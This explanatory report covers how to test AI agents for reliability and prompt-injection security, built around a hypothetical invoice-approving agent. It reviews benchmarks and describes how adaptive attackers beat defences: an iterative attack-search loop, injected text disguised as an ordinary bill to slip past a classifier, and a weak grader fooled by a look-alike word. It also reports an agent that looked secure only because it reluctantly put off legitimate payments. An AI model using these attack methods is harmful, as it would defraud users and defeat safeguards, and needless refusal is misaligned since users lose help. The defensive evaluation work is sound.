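An agent that fails when a date changes from 2025-01-15 to Jan 15, 2025 will also fail when an attacker makes the same change. If the company tested its agents only under attack, it would blame the attacker for that failure. It might then add a filter for hostile text, when the problem is how the agent reads dates. The company therefore first needs to know how often its agents fail when they are not under attack.

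The attack tests will also need harmless controls, because a hidden instruction adds text to an invoice, and extra text alone can distract a model. For every invoice with a hidden instruction, the company can test another with a harmless line of the same length in the same place. If the agent fails equally often on both, the extra text probably caused the failures.

### Four tests on one invoice

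The four tests repeat the task, reword the request, add irrelevant or false statements, and introduce faults in the tools. The table shows each test applied to the hypothetical invoice for 40 chairs, which the agent should approve.

| Test | Invented example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The agent does the task five times from the same starting state | Approve every time |
| Rewording | "can u check the chairs invoice against the PO & ok it if they match" | Approve |
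| Irrelevant statement | The request mentions that the supplier has moved its warehouse | Approve |
| False statement | The request mentions an order for 45 chairs, but both documents list 40 | Go by the documents and report the discrepancy |
| Tool failure | The first document search times out | Search again, then approve |
| Format change | The field "total_price" arrives as "totalPrice" | Approve |

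The false statement is the hardest to grade because a careful agent might approve the invoice and mention the discrepancy, or it might stop and ask. The company has to decide in advance which response counts as correct.

### Checking that the right answer is unchanged

Rewording a request can accidentally change the task. If "approve it if the two match" becomes "approve it if the totals are close", an agent may follow the new request correctly and still fail the test.

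A fluent rewording can still change the original meaning. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), researchers read 50 rewordings by each of three models. At least 94% of each model's rewordings were fluent, but the shares that kept the original meaning were 96%, 78% and 62%.

Reviewers should check whether the right answer has changed, which is a narrower test than whether the meaning has. In *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), human reviewers checked 800 altered questions for both. Depending on the dataset, 87% to 94% kept their meaning and 91% to 99% kept the same answer. For agents, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) scores each change from 1 to 5 for whether the correct tool call is still clear.

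A change can also make the task harder without changing the answer. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, put new names and numbers into 100 problems from GSM8K. All 25 models it tested tended to do worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as evidence that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also had larger numbers on average, which accounted for half of those cases.

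The opposite can happen when a model writes the rewordings. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from eight benchmarks. On the six multiple-choice ones, the most damaging word-level change, such as adding typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5% on average, while the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4%. Models may cope well with paraphrases, but GPT-4o wrote these, and the researchers suggest it may have standardised the language and made the questions easier. The company should therefore include some rewordings written by people.

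*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) adds clauses to logic puzzles using variables that appear nowhere else, so the clauses cannot affect whether the puzzle has a solution. Other additions must be checked to make sure they neither change the answer nor give it away. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a model check each distracting text for both problems, which removed 2.7% of the samples.

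Reviewers should finish checking the altered questions before any agent runs, so that nobody can discard one because of its results. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports doing this with 746 altered questions. An AI screen approved 707, rejected 18 for changed meaning and 10 for breaking the rules or bad grammar, and marked 11 as uncertain. The paper does not treat the approved questions as certified equivalents of the originals. In the company's suite, an expert in each domain should check a sample of the approved questions by hand.

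### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines repetition, rewording, faults and format changes in one study. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in (1) success or failure, (2) the mix of actions, (3) the order of actions and (4) cost |
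| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when (5) tools fail, (6) formats change and (7) the request is reworded |
| Predictability | (8) Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, (9) whether successes get higher confidence than failures, and (10) the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | (11) The share of tasks without a rule violation and (12) how mild the violations are when they occur |

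The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general-assistance questions from GAIA and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline requests because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times, with the setting that controls random variation at zero where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, and other runs added tool faults or changed formats. In one τ-bench format change, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and the field names changed style.

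Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The dimensions also progressed unevenly:

- Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Most models scored near the maximum with tool faults and format changes, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely, especially on GAIA.
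- Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better. Their ability to tell which tasks they had failed improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.
- The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The near-perfect fault scores are weaker evidence than they look because, in the published pseudocode, few of the injected faults reach the agent. The study injected faults into 20% of tool calls, but the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent encounters a fault in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would encounter no faults in about 81% of its runs.

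Some rewordings may also have made tasks easier. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample rewording names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out.

The study tested only one architecture on each benchmark, so it cannot show whether a different architecture would be more reliable. The company can still use the metrics to compare its two architectures, as long as it knows what each formula leaves out.

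### Consistency and repeated success

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task. Outcome consistency, the first of the twelve metrics, is

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

If a fraction p of a task's runs succeed, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if all or none succeed, 0.36 if one or four succeed, and 0.04 if two or three succeed.

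An agent that always fails has p = 0 on every task, so its consistency score is a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure consistency separately from ability. Predictable failures are also easier to work around than random ones. But a customer can't interpret the score without the success rate.

The score also depends on the number of runs. With one run per task, p is always 0 or 1, so every agent scores 1. With five runs, an agent that has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task scores 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

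Customers may care more about how often the agent succeeds on every run of a task than about its average success rate. If it has a 90% chance of completing a task and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in five runs is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This figure can't be calculated from the average alone. An agent that always completes 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other ten also averages 90%, but it succeeds five times out of five on 90% of tasks.

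τ-bench measures repeated success with a statistic called pass^k. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the statistic is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For seven successes in eight runs, 21 of the 56 possible groups of five contain only successes, which gives 0.375. Raising 7/8 to the fifth power gives 0.51, and this shortcut is too high on average. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting success in all of k runs because average accuracy measures only capability.

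### What the robustness ratio hides

All three robustness metrics use the same formula, capped at 1:

robustness = perturbed accuracy / normal accuracy

Suppose one agent's success rate falls from 80% to 64% when tools fail, and another's falls from 30% to 27%. (These figures and those in the rest of this discussion are invented.) The ratio of success with faults to success without them is 0.80 for the first agent and 0.90 for the second, so the second is more robust by this measure. But it fails 73% of tasks when tools fail, compared with 36% for the first.

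The ratio also hides changes that cancel out. If, after rewording, the agent fails ten tasks it used to complete and completes ten it used to fail, the ratio is exactly 1. The wording may or may not have caused those changes. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks would, on average, lose 16 successes and gain 16 between two identical runs. The company can tell only by comparing the changes under rewording with the changes under repetition. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once, so they treat their estimate of sensitivity to wording as an upper limit.

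A smaller problem is that the cap makes the ratio slightly lower than 1 on average, even when a change has no real effect. Luck will sometimes raise the score and sometimes lower it, and the cap removes only the increases.

| Metric | What it can hide | Raw numbers to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Constant failure, or too few runs | Success rate, runs per task, and how many tasks had 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 successes |
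| Success in all of k runs | Whether failures are spread out or confined to a few tasks | The same numbers |
| Robustness ratio | A low starting point, an improvement above 1, or changes that cancel out | Both success rates, the number of tasks, and the tasks broken and repaired, with the same counts for plain repetition |

The ratio is also the wrong measure for the company's claim, which is about a lead in percentage points. If faults reduce the planning-and-checking agent's score from 55% to 44% and the plain loop's from 50% to 40%, both have a ratio of 0.80, but the lead falls from five points to four, below the company's target.

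### Distractors and false premises

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They added random documents, unrelated chat histories, or text that resembled the question but did not help answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9% with random documents, 20% with chat histories and 38% with the look-alike text. Most of the added texts were long, which could itself lower scores, so the difference between random and look-alike text is better evidence that resemblance matters than the 38% fall alone.

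The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is based on a harmonic mean, which gives heavy weight to very low scores. The model's score on one customer-service dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and this dominates the result. An ordinary average of its 11 scores falls by about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean falls by 38% and the ordinary average by 29%.

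In the result most relevant to the company, Lee and colleagues gave the models tools and a multi-step workflow. Scores improved on clean tasks but fell below those of the models alone when the tasks contained distractors. The researchers suggest that the agents relied too readily on irrelevant text and carried early mistakes into later steps. A written plan could also carry a mistake forward if the planner relies on a distractor at the start.

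Other models ignore irrelevant material well. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested small open-weight models on four-step deductions with up to 128 irrelevant rules added. Several models, including Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b, still answered every question correctly, but DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules. Short formal rules are probably easier to ignore than a long document on the right subject, so the company should use distractors that resemble the documents in each domain.

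False premises are a separate test, because they can change the right answer. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to approve an invoice that does not exist, the agent should report that it doesn't exist. As with the impossible arithmetic questions described earlier, models often try to answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models could recognise the flaws in unanswerable maths problems but often failed to decline them. The company's final check might help if it explicitly covers whether the task is possible.

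The wording of a false premise can also affect whether an agent accepts it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes earlier research on health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question assumed them more strongly. The company could therefore test both "is there an invoice from this supplier?" and "approve the invoice this supplier sent yesterday" when no such invoice exists. It should pair each impossible task with a possible one and report the two success rates separately. Otherwise, an agent that objects to everything would score well.

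### Making the tools fail

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools to delay, drop or corrupt the tools' replies, or replace them with error messages. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in open-source tool projects. About 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning they recurred on every later matching call. People tend to report lasting faults more than brief ones, so the researchers describe the mix as a stress test.

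One experiment tested three architectures with two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss on 25 tasks. Each combination ran three times without the fault-injection program, three times with the program present but inactive, and three times with it injecting faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. The inactive program made no detectable difference, so the faults themselves probably lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

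This 60% fall is compatible with the near-perfect scores in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, because the faults behind it were far more persistent. A permanent fault can also make a task impossible, so no agent could keep its full score. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates faults that a retry can fix, such as a brief timeout, from those it cannot, such as a suspended account. For the second kind, the company should give the agent credit for stopping and reporting the problem.

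In 12% of the runs with faults enabled, no fault occurred, often because the agent never called a tool. Without these runs, the fall is 67% instead of 60%. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for appropriate use of tools. The company therefore needs to record how many faults each run encountered.

These counts also affect comparisons between architectures. Agents built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lost about 0.9 points less than agents with a plan-and-execute architecture, but they also encountered an average of only 2.3 faults per run, compared with 8.6. Their smaller loss could reflect better error handling or just fewer faults. The larger model was not detectably more fault-tolerant than the smaller one, although the plausible range included a modest effect in either direction.

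The same problem arises between domains. If each call has a 10% chance of failing, an accounting task with 4 calls has a 34% chance of at least one fault, while an archival task with 40 calls has a 99% chance. The agent would seem less robust in archival history even if it handled faults equally well in both domains. The company could instead inject one fault per task at a point that both architectures must reach, such as the first document search. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same random seeds for every method to keep random faults comparable.

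Faults without an error message may be the most dangerous. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded real tool replies and replayed them with one of 12 types of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. Most failures came from agents confidently using incorrect tool output, and few came from crashes.

An agent can catch such an error only if something else contradicts it. Suppose the search returns a corrupted purchase order that lists 30 chairs at €100 each but still gives a total of €4,000. The agent could notice that the figures do not add up. If the fault also changed the total to €3,000, a decision to reject the invoice would pass the company's final check, because the check would compare it with the same corrupted copy. The check could catch the error by fetching the purchase order again, provided the fault had ended.

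## Testing against an attacker who adapts

A random fault that lowers the total on a purchase order may make the agent reject a good invoice, whereas a dishonest supplier would look for a change that makes it approve a bad one, and would try another if the first failed. Testers can therefore sample faults at random, but they have to search for attacks. A careless search can make a weak agent look secure by missing attacks that would work.

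### Writing a threat model

A threat model sets the limits of the search, including where hostile text can enter. The company might write two threat models for its accounting tasks. All the details in this example are invented.

| | Opportunist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A payment for goods never delivered | The same payment, or a copy of the supplier list |
| Knowledge | Some AI agent checks the invoices | The architecture's design, including the final check |
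| Access | Learns only whether the money arrives | Watches the replies and tool requests of a purchased copy |
| Entry points | The supplier's own invoices | Invoices, delivery terms and one tool's description |
| Budget | Ten invoices | 400 attempts per task and a week of an expert's time |

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) lists six possible attacker goals: stealing data, inserting content into the output, manipulating decisions, making the service unavailable, compromising the system or its tools, and obtaining content that a policy forbids. An agent that never makes a fraudulent payment may still leak the supplier list, so the company has to test each goal it wants to make a claim about.

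Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of attacker access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. At the second level, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and at the third, only the final text. They assume the attacker has ample computing power at every level, because they want to know whether a defence works at all.

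Security researchers also usually assume the attacker knows how the system works. This is reasonable for a commercial product, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it. The company should therefore base its claim on the specialist and use the opportunist to estimate everyday risk.

### Hostile users and hostile content

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the agent break its provider's rules, whereas in a prompt injection, the user is honest and somebody else is the attacker. If a bookkeeper asks the agent to approve an invoice that has no purchase order, the agent should refuse. If a supplier hides the same request in an invoice, the agent should ignore it and finish the bookkeeper's task.

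The available defenses also depend on whether the user is honest or hostile. With an honest user, the architecture can use the request to define what the agent may do and block everything else. This doesn't work with a hostile user, because the request is part of the attack.

The company should report attacks through outside content separately from attacks by the user. In the public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the former succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and the latter in 5.7%. The combined figure, 12.7%, depends on how many participants tried each kind, and the company's claim concerns only prompt injection.

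### Pairing an honest task with an attacker's task

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. In one banking test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker, who can edit that file, wants the money to go to a different account.

The benchmark pairs every user task in a simulated environment with every attacker's task in that environment. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 389 pairs, with 144 from banking (16 user tasks × 9 attacker's tasks), 105 from the messaging service Slack and 140 from travel booking.

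After each run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both programs examine the environment, such as the list of payments in the simulated bank, and not the agent's own report. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Attacker fails | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | The agent is useful and resisted the attack | The user may not notice the harm |
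| User's task not completed | The attack did no direct harm, but the user got no help | The agent worked for the attacker instead |

A strict check of the final state can miss an agent that tried to obey the attacker but made a mistake. If the agent sends money to a mistyped account number, the check counts the attack as a failure, so an agent can look more secure because it copies numbers badly. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) also counted harmful attempts with wrong or missing details, which raised some attack success rates by up to 6.2 percentage points.

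### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

Testers write a static attack in advance and use it unchanged against every agent. AgentDojo comes with such attacks, and developers often report how few of them succeed. The success rate can be low for reasons that have little to do with security.

Sometimes the model already resists the particular wording of a test attack. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would also have shown a 0% attack success rate. When the researchers searched for attacks suited to the undefended model, the attacks they found succeeded in 75% of cases.

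In other cases, the defence detects the style of the attack. PIGuard, a small classifier trained to detect injections, removed nearly all of the standard attack in the banking test above, which was plainly addressed to an AI assistant. Ma and colleagues then found a version that looked like an ordinary bill with updated payment details. No sentence in it read as a command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

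This problem is older than AI agents. Ma and colleagues recall that image recognition researchers published many defences that failed against attacks designed for them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively. A defence that passes a test described as adaptive may therefore still be weak, because the test may not have searched hard enough for a successful attack.

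### Twelve defences against a strong attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They describe all their attacks as versions of one loop:

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes one or more candidate attacks.
2. **Score.** The attacker tries them on the defended system and rates how close each came to the goal.
3. **Select.** The attacker keeps the most promising ones.
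4. **Update.** The attacker uses the results to revise the candidates or the method of writing them, then starts again.

The scores need to show partial progress. If they recorded only success or failure, the attacker would have little to learn from and would essentially be guessing until an attempt worked. So in one version, a second language model rated each failed attempt from 1 to 10.

The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes. Search methods have a language model rewrite earlier candidate attacks. The fourth family was attacks by people, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

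For most of the twelve defences, at least one attack method succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives some of the results for the search method on AgentDojo. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls as before, since these must have come from the content the agent read.

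| Defence | Model | User tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
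| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 0% | 71% | 110 |

A query is one attempt on the defended agent. The medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded. The "above 90%" headline figure does not hold for every model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence, which is still very high for an agent that can spend money.

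As a group, people did better than the search program. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded on each one, while the program succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the program ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one beat the program, with 75%, and two did worse.

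Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside content. Their attacks were bound to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, because hostile text arrives too late to change the plan. The company's architecture also begins with a written plan, but it lacks this protection because its control logic enforces only the final check. The model can therefore read a hostile invoice and depart from the plan. The final check reads the invoice too, so a specialist may be able to write text that misleads the model and passes the check.

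### A cheaper attacker

AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, automates a much more limited attacker. This attacker can place text where the agent will read it, but doesn't know the user's request or which defence is in use. The attacker's only feedback is how many times the attack succeeded.

The attacker begins with known attacks. In each round, a language model analyzes the most successful ones, proposes reasons the others failed, and writes a new version. AutoDojo inserts it into a document that several user tasks require the agent to read, and counts the tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. After six rounds, it keeps the best new version. This takes far fewer queries than the search by Nasr and colleagues, which allowed up to 800 per case.

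Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. They also tested two of the models on three sets of tasks from another benchmark, AgentDyn. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. The first three defences below "None" filter content or restrict tool calls by rule, while the last three follow a plan or track where data came from. "Under attack" refers to AutoDojo's attacks.

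| Defence | User tasks completed without attack | User tasks completed under attack | Static attack success | AutoDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 41.4% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 45.8% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 45.8% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 42.4% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 49.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
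| CaMeL | 26.3% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The most striking result is the rise in attack success against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, but this happened only with this model. With the other four models, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard in 0.8% to 10.5% of cases.

The last four rows are system-level defences, which limit what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise hostile text. Progent permits only tool calls that fit a policy derived from the user's request, and DRIFT compares each action with a planned sequence. ROPE blocks a sensitive value, such as an account number, if it came from untrusted content. CaMeL writes a program from the user's request alone and checks the origin of the data in each tool call. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was at most 9.0% for each of the four defences with every one of the five models.

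This protection can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed only 26.3% of user tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. Progent lowered task completion only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it cut the same model's success rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE cut it only to 43.3%. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, so an independent attack on ROPE would be a more convincing test.

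A search can also produce weaker attacks than the ones it started from. Without a defence, the static attack beat AutoDojo by 6 points, because Ma and colleagues did not let AutoDojo return any of its starting attacks unchanged. A real attacker would use whatever worked, so the company should count a task as vulnerable if either a static or an adaptive attack succeeds.

### What a strong and a limited attacker can show

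Nasr and colleagues show that skilled and well-funded attackers can break these twelve defences, but their success rates do not estimate how often ordinary attackers would succeed. If a defence survived such a search, that would be good evidence in its favour. AutoDojo's successes show that even an attacker with little information and a small budget can get through. Its failures are weaker evidence, because a more determined attacker might still succeed.

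Both studies tested PIGuard, with very different results. Nasr and colleagues broke it in 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, while AutoDojo broke it in 0.8% to 28.0%. The attackers' strength probably explains some of this difference, but the models and tasks also differed. Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, and Ma and colleagues left out its office tasks.

Knowing more about a defense can help or hinder an attacker. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search full details of the MELON defense, the search's success rate against one model rose from 76% to 95%. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo the PIGuard filter's scores and the reason for each failure, AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacking model tailored its text to get past the filter, and the text was less effective at directing the agent. The company should therefore run the specialist's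 search both with and without inside information and keep the stronger attack for each task.

Attack success also depends on how much the user's request specifies. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request specified the action and all its details. This rose to 31.1% when the agent had to find details such as the payee in a document, and to 54.2% when the document also determined the action. The last figure covers only 24 cases from four user tasks. Still, a company that tests only precise requests could greatly underestimate the risk, since people use agents partly to avoid specifying every detail.

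### From one attempt to a hundred

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the Agent Red Teaming challenge, a month-long competition in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 participants attacked AI agents to find weaknesses. The agents were built on 22 models and tested in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office where the agent must not reveal another patient's records.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which around 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The success rate was 12.7% by session and 100% by forbidden behaviour, since participants eventually got every model to show every behaviour they were targeting. An attack success rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether it is a share of attempts, sessions or behaviours.

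The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten queries, most models failed on close to 100%, and with a hundred, nearly all of them failed on nearly every behaviour. These attacks had already worked on some model, so failure rates rose faster than they would for an attacker starting from nothing. The models are now old, but the effect of repeated attempts still applies.

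A simple formula shows why. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, this gives an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Reporting only the 2% would make the agent look safe against a supplier who can send an invoice every day.

The company should measure the attacker's success rate after 1, 10 and 100 queries instead of calculating the later rates from the first, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failure, which makes the rate rise faster than the calculation predicts. Some tasks may also resist every attack, which makes it rise more slowly.

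### One model call or the whole agent

Simulating a whole agent takes a lot of resources, so some tests cover only the step where the model receives hostile text. Bazinska and colleagues call such a step a threat snapshot. It specifies everything the model would receive at that step, where the attack goes, and how to score the model's response. The model stores nothing between calls, so testers can recreate the step without running the earlier ones.

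The b3 benchmark has 30 snapshots, made from ten simulated applications at three levels of protection each. The researchers built the test from 194,331 different attacks by people playing an online game. Across 31 models, they found that stronger reasoning improved security, while larger size did not. The Agent Red Teaming results on reasoning were inconclusive.

A snapshot test is useful for choosing a model, but it can miss the effect of the architecture. In an invented example, the model requests a fraudulent payment in 30 of 100 tests. The plain loop makes all 30 payments, while the planning-and-checking architecture stops 20 of them at its final check. A snapshot of the moment when the model reads the invoice would give both architectures the same score. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that the components around the model are crucial to a real agent's security.

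Testing the whole agent can also reveal harm that the check comes too late to prevent, such as an outage after a hostile log entry. The company needs whole-agent tests to support its claim, and can then use snapshots to find the step where an attack first affected the agent.

### Three numbers together

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. Every security result therefore needs three numbers: how often the agent completes user tasks without an attack, how often it completes them under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

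In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. With its default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero in AgentDojo trials. When the researchers read the records, they found that the agent had often put off payments because the request left out details, so part of its apparent security came from reluctance to act.

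The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. With these instructions, their combined adaptive attacks succeeded on 97.6% of banking cases when the content arrived as text, and on 9.5% when it arrived as images. The earlier zero may have come from weaker attacks, so the new instructions may not explain the whole rise. But without the instructions, the researchers could hardly have measured how much the image defence helped.

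That defence also lowers task success, by an amount that depends on the work. Claude Haiku 4.5's success at customer service fell by only 2.1 points, from 50.4% to 48.3%. In software repair, where one misread character can ruin a change, it fell from 66% to 57%. The defence's effectiveness also depends on the model, since the same pool of attacks still succeeded on 97.8% of banking cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

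The company's final check could make the architecture look safer than it is, as happened with the cautious agent. If the check keeps sending work back until time runs out, the architecture will make fewer fraudulent payments but also fewer legitimate ones. The company should first compare the architecture's success with the plain loop's when there is no attack, then compare how much success each loses under attack. It should also run the harmless controls described earlier, to separate the effect of the attack from that of the extra text.

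An agent may also avoid an attack by never opening the document that contains it, so the company should record how many runs reached the hostile text. If one architecture opens fewer documents, that may be an advantage, but it doesn't show that the agent can resist hostile text once it reads it.

### When to stop searching

No search can try every possible attack, so the company needs a stopping rule before it begins. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but results varied a lot between searches, so restarting might have led to a successful attack. Ma and colleagues doubled their attacker's rounds from six to twelve, which raised its overall success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%, with most of the gain coming from the travel tasks. Even when one search method stops improving, another might still find a better attack.

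The company could use the following rule, whose numbers are invented:

1. Before the test, choose ten tasks from each of the five held-out domains and pair each with one attacker's goal. This gives 50 cases.
2. For each case and architecture, run two separate searches of up to 200 queries. End a search early only if one attack succeeds in two runs.
3. Give an expert 20 hours per architecture to attack the cases that neither search broke.
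4. If more than 5% of the cases fell in the last quarter of the query budget, double that budget for both architectures, once. If cases are still falling at that rate, describe the result as a lower limit.
5. Choose the best attack for each case and run it five more times. Calculate the attack success rate from these 250 new attempts.

The last step matters because the most successful of hundreds of attacks may have succeeded by luck. It also tests both architectures with the same number of attempts, whereas a search that stops at its first success makes fewer attempts on the weaker agent. Attacks often transfer between agents, so the company should add those found against one architecture to the candidates for the other.

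Someone has to read the attacks graded as successful before counting them, because an attacker can exploit a weak grader as easily as an agent can. In the Agent Red Teaming challenge, one participant had to make an agent speak a forbidden language. The participant got it to repeat a single word that resembles an English one, and the automatic grader accepted this. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason.

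The attacker should get the same number of queries against each architecture, even if the planning-and-checking agent costs more to run. The attacker pays for writing attacks, while the customer pays for the agent's computation. Matching the searches by dollar cost would subject the more expensive agent to fewer attacks, making its test easier.

Published studies state their budgets in different units:

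| Attack | Budget | What the attacker saw |
|---|---|---|
| Search by Nasr and colleagues | Up to 800 queries per case | The agent's output and, for filters, the filter's score |
| Competition by Nasr and colleagues | More than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes | The agent's reasoning and tool calls |
| AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues | Six rounds per attacker's goal and document | The number of successes |
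| Experts hired by Zhang and colleagues | Seven people, 144 hours and about $20,000 | The agent's responses and tool calls |

None of these units is enough by itself, because a hundred queries by an expert who can watch every tool call may be a stronger test than a thousand by a program that receives only a record of which attempts succeeded. The company should state the queries per case, the number of separate searches, the attacking model, the expert hours, the money spent and the feedback available. Under the rule invented for this example, the initial automated searches could use 50 × 2 × 200 = 20,000 queries per architecture.

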